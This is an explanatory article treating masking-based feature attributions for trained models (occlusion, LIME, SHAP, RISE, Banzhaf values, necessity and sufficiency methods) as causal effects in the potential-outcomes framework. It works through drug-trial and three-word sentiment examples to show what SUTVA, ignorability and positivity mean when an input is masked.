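# Feature attributions as causal effects: SUTVA, ignorability and positivity when a trained model's input is masked

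## Feature attribution and the potential-outcomes framework

A feature attribution is a set of scores that divides the credit for one output of a trained model among the parts of its input. A trained model is a function with internal numbers, called weights, that a computer has fitted to examples. It might take in a photograph and return a score for "dog", or take in a patient's record and return a risk of heart disease. A feature is a part of the input that an analyst can keep or remove, such as a word, a patch of the photograph or a column of the record. A large positive score should mean that the feature pushed the output up. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, "feature" can also mean any meaningful piece of information that a network's activations encode, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). Features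 in this sense are inside the model rather than in its input.

### Scores from removing parts of an input

Many attribution methods experiment on the model by removing part of the input, running the model again, and measuring how much the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 such methods and showed that each is defined by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to measure (such as a single prediction or the error over a whole dataset), and how to summarise the results as one number per feature.

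Four of these methods are very common. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image classifiers in 2014, slides a blank patch across a picture and scores each position by how far the output falls. LIME (2016) repeatedly hides random sets of features, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and reports that model's coefficients. SHAP (2017) uses the Shapley value from game theory, which scores a feature by the change in output when it is added to the features already present, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. RISE (2018) applies many random masks to an image, where a mask is a list of ones and zeros marking which features to keep and which to remove, and scores each spot by the average output over the masks that left it visible.

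Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so the analyst has to replace whatever is removed with a stand-in, such as a zero, a blur, or a value drawn from other data. The choice of stand-in can change the scores substantially. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model that multiplies two numbers. The input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. Replacing either number with 0 reduces the output to 0, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 1, while the Shapley value splits the credit and gives each a score of one half. If the stand-in for the first number is 1 instead, and the stand-in for the second is still 0, removing the first number no longer changes the output. Both methods then give the first number a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. All of these scores are correct, but they measure different quantities for the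 same model.

Attribution methods can give substantially different scores on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. To judge which score is right, we first have to define what quantity the score is meant to measure and the conditions under which the procedure measures it.

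Covert and colleagues trace feature removal back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where something happens with a case where it does not, when the two are alike in every circumstance but one. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, had already described this method as almost an exact statement of what a causal effect is. Yet research on causal inference and research on explaining models have developed mostly in parallel. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) observe this about the two fields' use of counterfactuals in *From What Ifs to Insights*.

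### A drug trial with half its table missing

Take a trial of a drug for high blood pressure. Each patient is a unit, the thing on which a treatment acts. The treatment T equals 1 for a patient who takes the drug and 0 for one who takes a placebo. For each patient there are two potential outcomes: Y(1), the blood pressure a month later if the patient takes the drug, and Y(0), the blood pressure a month later if the patient takes the placebo. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). The average effect is the mean of those differences over all the patients. For an invented trial with four patients, the full truth might look like this:

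| Patient | Y(1), drug | Y(0), placebo | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 130 | 140 | −10 |
| Ben | 125 | 145 | −20 |
| Cara | 150 | 145 | +5 |
| Dev | 135 | 150 | −15 |
| Mean | 135 | 145 | −10 |

No trial produces this complete table. Ana takes either the drug or the placebo that month, so we observe only one of her two outcomes. The same is true of the other three, so four of the eight outcomes remain unknown. We can't observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, and therefore can't observe the treatment's effect on that unit. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

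A trial can recover the average effect. Suppose the investigators pick two of the four patients at random for the drug. There are six possible draws. If Ana and Ben get the drug, the treated patients average 127.5 and the others 147.5, a difference of −20. If Cara and Dev get it, the difference is 0. The other four draws give −7.5 twice and −12.5 twice. None of the six differences equals the true average effect of −10, but their mean does. With thousands of patients instead of four, the spread around that mean shrinks, and a single draw gives a good enough estimate.

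The idea of potential outcomes dates to a 1923 Polish paper on comparing crop varieties in a field divided into plots, translated as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990). Splawa-Neyman gave every plot an "unknown potential yield" for every variety. He pictured one urn per variety, holding a ball for each plot with that plot's yield written on it. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn makes its balls vanish from all the others, so only one yield per plot can be observed, which is the fundamental problem of causal inference. He proved that the expected difference between two varieties' observed averages equals the difference between their true averages. However, the exact standard deviation of the observed difference depends on how closely a plot's two yields correlate, which the experiment can't show because it never observes both. He advised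 assuming a perfect correlation and accepting a margin of error that may be too wide.

The statistician Donald Rubin usually gets credit for turning this into a general account of causation. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974), he set out to specify what randomisation contributes to estimating causal effects, alongside matching and other ways of controlling unwanted variation. Holland called the framework "Rubin's model", though he conceded that Rubin himself would date the ideas back to the statistician R. A. Fisher.

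Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to an alternative. A drug has an effect only in comparison with a placebo or another drug, just as the effect in the multiplying model depended on the stand-in value. He also required that every unit could have received either treatment. Schooling can be a cause of a test score in his sense because a student could have had different schooling.

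### The assumptions

Estimating an average effect when half the potential outcomes are missing requires four conditions. The first two are usually grouped as the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Yao, Chu and colleagues (2020) define SUTVA as these two conditions in *A Survey on Causal Inference*. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) call the same two requirements "consistency" in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*.

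No interference between units comes first. With n patients in the trial, patient i's outcome could in principle depend on what all n of them receive, which would make it Yᵢ(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ). The assumption is that only the patient's own treatment matters:

Yᵢ(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = Yᵢ(tᵢ)

Vaccine trials are the classic example of a SUTVA violation. An unvaccinated child is less likely to fall ill if the rest of the class has been vaccinated than if nobody has. The child's outcome without the vaccine, Y(0), depends on who else was vaccinated, so it has no single value.

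SUTVA also requires one version of each treatment. Whatever the label T = t covers, it has to produce the same outcome for a given patient, so that the outcome on record is the potential outcome the label refers to:

if Tᵢ = t, then Yᵢ = Yᵢ(t)

SUTVA assumes that a treatment has no meaningfully different versions, and differences in dosage can violate this. If the records list only "Medicine A" while some patients took a small dose and others a large one, a patient has no well-defined outcome under Medicine A. Yao and colleagues therefore treat different doses as different treatments. No statistic computed from the trial can settle whether the versions are alike enough. Feder and colleagues, citing the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, call this a "matter of expert agreement".

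Ignorability concerns who gets what. Treatment must be independent of the potential outcomes, possibly only after the analyst has conditioned on recorded background variables X such as age:

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ T, given X

Ignorability allows a strong relation between the treatment T and the observed outcome Y, which a drug that works will produce. It rules out sorting, where patients who would do well anyway end up in one treatment group. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1981), in *The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies*, give the standard medical case, in which patients at greater risk may be overrepresented in some treatment groups. If doctors save the new drug for the sickest patients and nobody records how sick each patient was, the drug will look worse than it is.

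Positivity, finally, requires that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment:

0 < P(T = 1 given X = x) < 1, for every x

Yao and colleagues imagine a clinic that always gives Medicine A to patients over 60. Its records therefore contain no information about how Medicine B works in people over 60, and collecting more data from the same clinic won't add any. An analyst can still extrapolate from younger patients, but the answer will depend on assumptions that the clinic's data can't check.

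### From group means to an average effect

Write E for an average over patients. What a trial delivers is the difference between the mean outcome of the treated and the mean outcome of the untreated. Three lines carry it to the average effect:

E(Y given T = 1) − E(Y given T = 0) = E(Y(1) given T = 1) − E(Y(0) given T = 0)

= E(Y(1)) − E(Y(0))

= E(Y(1) − Y(0))

SUTVA justifies the first line, because it lets us treat a treated patient's observed outcome as that patient's Y(1). Ignorability, stated here without conditioning on X, justifies the second, because if treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, the average Y(1) among treated patients equals the average Y(1) among all patients. The third line follows by arithmetic. Positivity is needed before the first line, because one of the two means is undefined unless both groups contain patients.

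The four-patient trial shows what goes wrong in the second line when ignorability fails. Suppose a doctor, rather than a lottery, chooses Ana and Ben for the drug. The observed difference is −20, twice the true average effect. Five of the ten extra points arise because Ana and Ben would have averaged 142.5 on the placebo, compared with 147.5 for Cara and Dev. The other five arise because the drug works better on Ana and Ben than on the group as a whole.

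When ignorability holds only after conditioning on X, the same argument runs inside each group of similar patients, and the analyst then averages over the groups in proportion to their share of the population. Yao and colleagues give recovery figures for two medicines that make the difference vivid:

| | Medicine A | Medicine B |
|---|---|---|
| Young patients | 234 of 270 (87%) | 81 of 87 (93%) |
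| Older patients | 55 of 80 (69%) | 192 of 263 (73%) |
| All patients | 289 of 350 (83%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |

Medicine A has a higher recovery rate than Medicine B overall but a lower one in both age groups, because most of its patients were young and young patients recover more often on either medicine. Weighting the age-specific rates by each age group's share of the 700 patients, 51% of whom were young, gives recovery rates of about 78% for Medicine A and 83% for Medicine B. This turns A's five-point lead into a five-point lead for B. The adjusted difference is the average causal effect only if no factor other than age influenced both the prescription and the recovery, which can't be confirmed from the table.

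Randomisation guarantees ignorability. If a coin decides who takes the drug, nothing about the patients, recorded or not, can influence the assignment. Positivity holds too, since a fair coin gives every patient a one-in-two chance of either treatment. But randomisation doesn't ensure that everyone assigned the drug receives the same version of it, and it doesn't stop patients from infecting one another. Feder and colleagues point out that a perfectly randomised experiment can still violate consistency. If the pharmacy dispenses two strengths of the drug under one name, without regard to who is collecting it, the trial estimates an average of the two strengths' effects, weighted by how often each was dispensed. That estimate is valid for the mixture, but it may not match the effect of any pill a patient could take.

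Randomisation also does not recover individual effects. In the invented trial, the treatment lowers blood pressure by ten points on average but raises Cara's by five. Holland notes that the average, however carefully one estimates it, may be irrelevant to someone interested in one particular unit. This is awkward for feature attribution because most users want to know about one prediction.

### When the patient is an input

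Holland described a way around the fundamental problem, using a light switch as his example. Someone who flicks the switch in a room may reasonably claim to know both outcomes, light on and light off, for that room. The claim assumes that the response does not depend on when the test takes place and that the first test does not affect the second. These assumptions cannot be made with certainty for any patient. A trained model with fixed weights and no random step in its computation satisfies them about as well as anything can, so a researcher can run it on the whole photograph, run it again with one patch greyed out, and compare the responses. Holland was writing about rooms and laboratory equipment, so the extension to neural networks is an inference, but it fits a contrast that Shmueli and colleagues draw. Causal inference uses group averages because it cannot compare both outcomes for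 one individual, whereas counterfactual explanations of a model's predictions concern a single case.

The rest of the potential-outcomes framework is still needed when a model's input is masked, partly because there can be too many masks to test them all. An input with 20 features has more than a million possible masks, so an analyst who can run the model only a few thousand times must sample masks and average the results. A grey patch is also only one of many possible replacements for the masked part of an image, much as "Medicine A" can be one of several doses. And a photograph with half its patches greyed out may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

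Greying out an image patch or changing the cholesterol figure in a patient's record shows how the model responds to the altered input, but not what would happen to the patient if the cholesterol itself changed. Sarpong and Commey call the confusion of attribution with causal analysis a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains, and Shmueli and colleagues warn that the correlations a model has learned need not match any causal structure in the world. Masking concerns only the effect on the model's output. For that effect, the open question is what no interference, a single version of each treatment, ignorability and positivity require when the unit is an input and the treatment is a mask.

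## Masking as an experiment and the effects it can measure

In a masking experiment the unit is one input x with d features, such as a review of d words or a photograph divided into d patches. The treatment is a mask m = (m₁, …, m_d), with mᵢ = 1 if feature i stays and 0 if the analyst removes it. A replacement rule r supplies the stand-ins for the removed features. The output of the model f on the result is the masked response, and it is the potential outcome of x under m:

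Yₓ(m) = f(r(x, m))

A patient in the blood-pressure trial had two potential outcomes, but an input with d features has 2^d, because each feature can be kept or masked regardless of the others.

Covert and colleagues describe the same object as a function of an input and a subset of its features. The function must return the model's ordinary output when the subset contains every feature, and it must not depend on the values of the removed features. Blurring part of a photograph fails the second condition, since a blurred mountain still looks like a mountain. Changing the replacement rule r would change the potential outcomes, so everything below holds r fixed.

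### Eight outcomes for three words

Suppose a model scores the sentiment of a review between 0 and 1, where 1 is fully positive, and the review is "not very good". With three features there are eight masked responses. The numbers are invented:

| Words retained | Positive-sentiment score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| not | 0.40 |
| very | 0.50 |
| good | 0.90 |
| not, very | 0.40 |
| not, good | 0.20 |
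| very, good | 0.96 |
| not, very, good | 0.10 |

Running a model with fixed weights eight times fills in all eight entries of the table, whereas if the unit were a patient, we could observe only one. This largely removes Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) lists being able to observe the outcome after an intervention on the input as a difference between a masking test and ordinary causal data.

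The fundamental problem of causal inference can return when an input has too many possible masks to run them all. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) covers a more severe case, in which the treatment is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose before training. Each potential outcome then requires a whole training run, so a researcher may be able to observe only one or two per input. Masking takes far less compute. Even when the analyst can't fill the whole table of potential outcomes, they can observe any particular pair of entries by running the model twice.

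What remains is to decide which entries to compare.

### Removal, retention and averages

The effect of a word depends on which other words are present when we add it. Each word has four possible contexts. For "not" and "good" they give these differences, always the score with the word minus the score without it:

| Other words retained | Effect of "not" | Effect of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.90 − 0.50 = +0.40 |
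| "very" only | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.96 − 0.50 = +0.46 |
| "good" only, or "not" only | 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
| both | 0.10 − 0.96 = −0.86 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 |

Write m₋ᵢ for the part of the mask that covers every feature except i. The effect of feature i in one context is then

Dᵢ(m₋ᵢ) = Yₓ(mᵢ = 1, m₋ᵢ) − Yₓ(mᵢ = 0, m₋ᵢ)

Removal from the full input gives the value of Dᵢ when all the other features stay (the bottom row of the table), which is the number occlusion reports. Retention alone gives the value when all the others are removed (the top row). For "good" the two have opposite signs: the word raises the score of an otherwise empty review by 0.40 and lowers the score of the actual review by 0.30. Both are correct, because "good" is positive by itself but "not" negates it in this review.

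An analyst who doesn't want to commit to one context can average over all of them. The average mask effect is

Aᵢ = Σ P(m₋ᵢ) × Dᵢ(m₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the 2^(d−1) contexts and P(m₋ᵢ) is the probability of each under the chosen mask distribution. Suppose a fair coin decides, separately for each other feature, whether it stays. Every context then has the same probability, 1/2^(d−1), and the average mask effect is

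(1/2^(d−1)) × Σ Dᵢ(m₋ᵢ)

*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the Banzhaf value. It is (−0.10 − 0.10 − 0.70 − 0.86)/4 = −0.44 for "not" and (0.40 + 0.46 − 0.20 − 0.30)/4 = +0.09 for "good".

The Shapley value comes from another lottery. First draw k, the number of other features to retain, with equal chances for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to d − 1. Then draw k of the other features at random. A context that retains k features has probability

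(1/d) × 1/C(d−1, k)

where C(d−1, k) counts the ways of choosing k features from d − 1. With three words, the contexts "none" and "both" each get probability 1/3, and the two one-word contexts get 1/6 each. For "not" this gives −0.10/3 − 0.10/6 − 0.70/6 − 0.86/3, or about −0.453. For "good" it gives 0.40/3 + 0.46/6 − 0.20/6 − 0.30/3, or about +0.077.

| | Removal from full input | Retention alone | Banzhaf | Shapley |
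|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.86 | −0.10 | −0.44 | −0.453 |
| very | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.023 |
| good | −0.30 | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.077 |
| Sum | −1.26 | +0.30 | −0.36 | −0.40 |

Only the Shapley values are guaranteed to add up to the difference between the model's output for the full review and for the empty one, 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40. That is a good reason to prefer them for dividing up a total. The removal column is the better choice for predicting what happens when somebody deletes a word from this review, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that its values don't add up to the difference.

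The Banzhaf and Shapley distributions over masks look nearly interchangeable for three words but differ more as the number of features grows. If a fair coin decides whether to keep each of 50 patches, more than 99% of the masks will keep between 16 and 34 of them, so a Banzhaf value describes the model's behaviour on photographs that are about half missing. The Shapley distribution gives nearly empty and nearly complete photographs as much weight as half-empty ones. Liu and colleagues report that many people find Banzhaf values more intuitive because all subsets count equally, but this weights subset sizes very unequally, since far more subsets contain about half the patches than contain almost none or almost all of them.

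The coin doesn't have to be fair, either. If each other word stays with probability p, the average mask effect of "good" is

(1 − p)² × 0.40 + p(1 − p) × (0.46 − 0.20) − p² × 0.30 = 0.40 − 0.54p − 0.16p²

At p = 0 this expression gives the effect of retention alone, at p = 1 the effect of removal from the full input, and at p = 1/2 the Banzhaf value. It crosses zero at p = 0.625, so with the same model, review and replacement rule, an analyst who retains 60% of the words on average finds that "good" raises the model's score, and one who retains 65% finds that it lowers it. Averaging the expression over p from 0 to 1 gives 0.077, which is again the Shapley value. The mask distribution is therefore part of the estimand, and an attribution score published without it is incomplete.

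The same goes for the scale of the output. Covert and colleagues note that some methods explain the log-odds, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. The Banzhaf value of "very" is −0.01 on the probability scale and +0.04 on the log-odds scale.

### Why the scores disagree

All the disagreement in the table comes from interactions between words. "Not" alone lowers the score by 0.10 and "good" alone raises it by 0.40. If these effects added up, "not good" would score 0.80. It scores 0.20, so the interaction between the two words is −0.60. The interaction of "very" with "good" is +0.06, and that of "not" with "very" is zero. Adding these effects gives 0.26 for the full review, but its actual score is 0.10. The remaining −0.16 is the interaction among all three words.

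Retention alone gives "good" its own +0.40 and no share of any interaction. Removal also counts every interaction involving the word in full, which gives 0.40 − 0.60 + 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.30. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the words involved, so "good" gets half of each two-word term and a third of the three-word term. The Banzhaf value also assigns half of each two-word term but only a quarter of the three-word term. This difference in the three-word term accounts for the entire gap between the last two columns, which is about 0.013 for every word.

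Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, call the effect of retaining a feature alone its pure effect, its Shapley value the partial effect, and the effect of removing it the full effect. They prove that when two such methods mask features in the same way, their scores differ only by weighted interaction terms, so the scores are equal for a purely additive model. For other models, *GRANITE* proposes splitting the inputs into regions where the interactions are weak. One example is the model 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, where X₂ is −1 or +1 with equal probability and random draws replace the removed features. The pure effect of X₁ is zero because the draws of X₂ average to zero, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. Both effects equal 3x₁ among inputs with X₂ = 1 and −3x₁ among the rest.

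This settles the disagreement by narrowing the question to each group of inputs. It doesn't determine which estimand an analyst should have chosen for the whole population, and for one fixed sentence like "not very good", the interaction between the words is the effect of interest.

### What RISE and LIME estimate

RISE averages the output over the masks that retained a feature. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) call this the "mean when included" in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. In a trial, it would be the average outcome of the treated group, without subtracting the control group's average. In the example, with fair independent coins, it is 0.275 for "not", 0.49 for "very" and 0.54 for "good".

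All three RISE scores are positive even though "not" lowers the model's score, so they can't be read as effects. Each RISE score equals the model's mean score over all eight masks, 0.495, plus half the word's Banzhaf value. For "not", this gives 0.495 − 0.22 = 0.275. If the coins are fair and independent, RISE therefore ranks features exactly as Banzhaf values do. However, a feature with no effect scores 0.495 rather than zero, and this reference point changes from one input to the next, so raw RISE scores are not comparable across images.

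In the simplest case, an ordinary unweighted regression over all 2^d masks, each coefficient of LIME's linear model is a difference between two group means. Liu and colleagues prove that these coefficients equal the Banzhaf values exactly, whatever the model. They code a retained feature as +1/2 and a removed one as −1/2. Over the complete set of masks, any two features have the same code in half the masks and opposite codes in the other half, so their columns in the regression are uncorrelated. Each feature's coefficient is therefore the mean output with the feature minus the mean output without it. For "not", that is 0.275 − 0.715 = −0.44.

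The theorem holds even when the line fits badly. In the example, the fitted line predicts 0.315 for the full review, but the true score is 0.10. The coefficients are correct averages over all the masks, but together they describe the prediction the user asked about poorly.

LIME in practice departs from this case by giving more weight to masks that leave the input nearly intact. Lin and colleagues give a formula for each of the other methods they cover, but note only that LIME's weights depend on implementation choices. If each removed feature multiplies the weight by the same factor below one, and the regression has no penalty on large coefficients, each coefficient is the average mask effect when a biased coin decides whether to keep each feature. A factor of one ninth corresponds to keeping each word with probability 0.9. "Good" then gets −0.22 instead of +0.09. As the factor approaches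 zero, LIME's coefficients approach the effects of removal from the full input. Kernel SHAP, the usual way to compute SHAP scores, also runs a regression, with weights chosen to give Shapley values.

When the analyst has to sample masks, the choice of estimator also affects the error. Liu and colleagues compared three estimators of the Banzhaf value on eight datasets, allowing each 20 model runs per feature. The simplest draws a context, runs the model with and without one feature, and averages the differences over many draws. The second uses one set of random masks for all features and, for each feature, compares the runs that kept it with those that did not, as a drug trial compares its two groups. Their own estimator fits the regression to a sample of masks and also runs the opposite of each sampled mask. On census records with 14 features, the median squared error relative to the size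 of the true values was 0.012 for the paired differences, 0.048 for the trial-style comparison and 0.0006 for the regression.

The trial-style comparison did worst even though it uses every run for every feature, probably because the other features vary between its two groups and add noise. A paired difference holds those features fixed. This is rarely possible in medical trials, but it takes no extra work with a model because the same input can receive both treatments.

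### Whether a queryable model needs the assumptions

If the analyst can compute every potential outcome, it is unclear why SUTVA, ignorability and positivity are still needed. Shmueli and colleagues compare the assumptions of causal inference with those of counterfactual explanations of a model. Causal inference rests on four familiar conditions, which they describe as beliefs about the data-generating process that the observed data can't directly test. For counterfactual explanations, they list only that the model is given and deterministic, so anyone can score any input and get the same result each time, and that some methods need the training data or access to the model's internals.

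They are discussing explanations found by searching for a change to the input that would flip a decision, such as "had the applicant's résumé mentioned Python, the model would have recommended an interview." They say that LIME and SHAP, which explain a numerical score, are not counterfactual explanations in this sense. A masking attribution is closer to their description of causal inference, since the analyst picks the treatments in advance and measures the outcomes. Their argument still applies to masking, because someone who has run all eight versions of "not very good" has no missing outcomes and can calculate the −0.44 directly.

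Zhang and Gao (2026) draw a similar boundary in *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, a statistical paper on measuring how much of an outcome's variation several randomised factors explain. Most earlier work on these measures, they write, assumed an "oracle", typically a machine-learning model that returns the outcome at any input the researcher chooses. They apply the measures to a survey experiment on attitudes to admitting immigrants, where no oracle exists and each observation gives one outcome under one combination of factors. To identify the measures without an oracle, they have to assume that the factors are independent of one another and that whatever else influences the outcome adds the same amount under every treatment.

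The sceptic is right that a complete table of model outputs leaves nothing to identify, but the assumptions still determine what the score means. This is an inference from the framework, which Shmueli and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a tool replaces removed words with a blank in half of its runs and with a placeholder in the other half. Its average is exact, but it measures the effect of a mixture of the two replacements, which the phrase "removing the word" doesn't reveal. Suppose instead that the tool always removes "not" and "very" together. Then no number of runs can separate the effects of the two words. In both cases every recorded output is correct, but the score doesn't measure what its label describes. If the analyst samples masks instead of running them all, ignorability also regains its ordinary statistical role.

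Scores described as causal can measure different things. Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, define the "individual causal effect" of a set of image patches as the class probability when the model gets only those patches, minus the probability when it gets the same number of patches picked at random. For the single word "good", this comes to 0.90 minus an average of 0.60, or +0.30, which matches none of the four estimands above. The definition suits their purpose of testing whether a method picks better patches than chance. On pictures of T-shirts and shoes, Grad-CAM averaged −0.113 with four patches, which means only that random patches gave a higher class probability on average. It doesn't show that Grad-CAM's patches pushed the probability down, as a reader used to treatment effects might conclude.

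### Necessary and sufficient features

Many users care more about the model's decision than its exact score. If a review counts as negative when it scores below 0.50, "not very good" is negative at 0.10. "Not" alone is still negative at 0.40, so "not" is sufficient for the label. Without "not" the review scores 0.96 and becomes positive, so "not" is also necessary. "Good" is neither sufficient nor necessary. Removing it moves the score by 0.30 but leaves the label negative, so measuring effects only on the decision can miss large changes in the score.

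The theory of actual causality, which defines when one particular event causes another, supplies a formal version. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) represents a classifier as a small causal model with a yes-or-no variable for whether each pixel is visible and one output that equals 1 if the masked image keeps its original class. An explanation is a set of pixels that preserves the class when all other pixels are masked, and that no longer does so if any pixel is removed from the set. This is retention alone, applied to a set instead of a single feature and to the label instead of the score.

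Finding such a set exactly is computationally intractable, so their tool ReX approximates it. ReX divides the image at random into four regions, runs the model with different combinations of them masked, and gives each region a responsibility score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other regions ReX must mask before this region becomes decisive. It subdivides the regions that matter, repeats the process from other random divisions, and averages the scores. It then adds pixels in order of responsibility until the model outputs the original class. The resulting sets averaged 3% to 5% of the image, and for a photograph of a ladybird less than 1% was enough.

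Those small sufficient sets guarantee the label only when everything else is masked. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a set of pixels sufficient for "ladybug", but the label changes to "eft", a young newt, when they restore a few more pixels from the same photograph. The label for the whole photograph is "ladybug". In another case, the model classified a photograph as a washbasin with confidence 0.6, and the sufficient set reproduced the label with confidence 0.04.

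Kelly and Chockler respond by adding conditions. They define a necessary set by the opposite experiment, masking the set and leaving the rest, and a complete set as one that is both sufficient and necessary. They also let the user require a minimum share of the original confidence. In the three-word review, the model's confidence in "negative" is 0.90. If we require four fifths of that, "not" alone, at 0.60, no longer qualifies, and the smallest sufficient set becomes "not good" at 0.80, which includes a positive word even though the verdict is negative. With ReX's ranking of the pixels, about 4% of an image was enough on average to recover the class, but matching the original confidence took about 53%.

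Features can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, most clearly when they are redundant. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, illustrate this with heart recordings, in which a heart attack often raises one segment of the trace in some leads and lowers it in others. Either pattern alone might preserve a model's diagnosis, but if the model relies mainly on the raised segment, only masking that one changes the diagnosis. The paper defines a mask's probability of necessity and sufficiency as the chance that retaining the selected parts preserves the prediction and that removing them changes it. This depends on chance because the replacement rule draws substitute values at random. With a fixed rule and one input, the probability could only be 0 or 1.

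In a drug trial, we can't estimate this quantity without further assumptions, because it depends on how both potential outcomes combine in the same patient, and we observe only one of them. Splawa-Neyman had the same problem when he needed the correlation between two potential yields of the same plot. With a trained model, we can observe both outcomes for the same input, so we can calculate the quantity by counting.

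For some inputs, even the responses to every possible mask don't show which features the model uses. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if X₁ − X₂ is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise, and ignores a third feature, X₃. The input is (1, 1, 1) and the replacement for every feature is 0. No combination of ones and zeros makes X₁ − X₂ exceed 1, so all eight masked responses are 0. Every estimand in this section therefore gives X₁ and X₃ the same score, although the model uses X₁ and ignores X₃.

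Their method, FANS (Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency), looks for the difference at neighbouring inputs. To measure necessity, it collects inputs similar to the original whose prediction changes when it perturbs the chosen features. It then perturbs the other features of those inputs instead and counts how often the prediction stays the same. To measure sufficiency, it starts from inputs whose prediction stays the same when it perturbs the other features, then perturbs the chosen ones instead and counts how often the prediction changes. It weights the two proportions by how often their starting conditions occur and adds them. In the example, X₃ gets zero because perturbing it never changes the prediction, while X₁ can score above zero.

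Chen and colleagues report that FANS outperforms existing attribution methods on six image and graph benchmarks, but it also changes the estimand. For each set of features, FANS chooses the neighbourhood size and the threshold for counting a change that maximise the set's score. Each score describes a group of inputs around x, which may differ between sets, and comparing two scores means comparing two maxima.

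### Concepts absent from the input

A mask can only remove what the input contains. Suppose the review had been "very good", with a score of 0.96. The model's four masked responses would show that removing "good" from the full review lowers the score by 0.46 and removing "very" lowers it by 0.06. Inserting "not" would lower the score to 0.10, so the absence of that word is a large part of why the review scores well. The masked responses cannot show this effect because the mask has no entry for "not".

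Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study this gap in image classifiers. They say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs only a negative connection from a neuron that detects the concept and another source of positive input to activate it when the concept is missing. A classifier might recognise an Irish setter partly by the lack of a spaniel's snout, but photographs of Irish setters contain no spaniel snouts to mask.

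Their remedy is to change the unit by computing attributions for "Irish setter" on photographs of other things, including spaniels, where the snout is present and should get a negative score. They tested the idea on a small network built by hand so that left-to-right motion triggers a response and motion in the opposite direction suppresses it. Standard attribution on the left-to-right sequence did not reveal the suppression, but attribution on a sequence with motion in both directions did. They caution that such a negative score isn't proof by itself, since attribution methods can be noisy. A direct check would be to insert the concept into the original image and run the model again, but no mask of that image makes that change.

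## No interference and the choice of unit

Rubin's 1986 wording of SUTVA, which *Regression and Causality* (2020) quotes, requires a unit's outcome under a treatment to be the same "no matter what treatments the other units receive". Whether a masking experiment meets this requirement depends on what we call a unit. So far the unit has been the whole input. But an attribution scores each word or patch separately, so one might also treat each feature as a unit whose treatment is being kept or masked.

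### Words as units

If we treat each word of "not very good" as a separate patient, no interference requires "good" to have a single outcome when it is kept, whether or not the other two words are masked. In the example it has four: 0.90 alone, 0.96 with "very", 0.20 with "not" and 0.10 with both.

The words in a review share one outcome, the review's score, so even a purely additive model violates the no-interference assumption under a strict reading. Removing "not" would change the score recorded for "good". This violation would be harmless because the effect of "good" would be the same in every context. In a network with interactions, the effect of "good" changes with context, here from +0.46 to −0.30, so it has no definite value until we specify what happens to the other words.

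Vaccine researchers call this structure partial interference, meaning that people can affect one another's outcomes within a group but not between groups (*Designs for Vaccine Studies*). The words of one review form such a group.

An analyst who only ever removes "good" can miss the interference, because they see only a score of 0.10 with the word and 0.40 without it. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) distinguishes SUTVA, which covers every conceivable assignment, from a weaker condition that covers only the assignments an experiment can produce. This analyst's experiment satisfies the weaker condition for "good" because the other two words never change, but SUTVA still fails.

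### Reviews as units

When the whole review is the unit and the full mask is its treatment, "not" and "good" become two components of one treatment, like two fertilisers on the same plot. If one fertiliser works only in the presence of the other, that is an interaction, which violates no assumption.

Statisticians call an experiment that varies several components at once a factorial design. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, define SUTVA for these designs in terms of the whole combination of treatments a unit receives. They don't discuss neural networks, but a mask over d features is one of 2^d such combinations, so the definition applies directly, and the dependence between words can then be measured.

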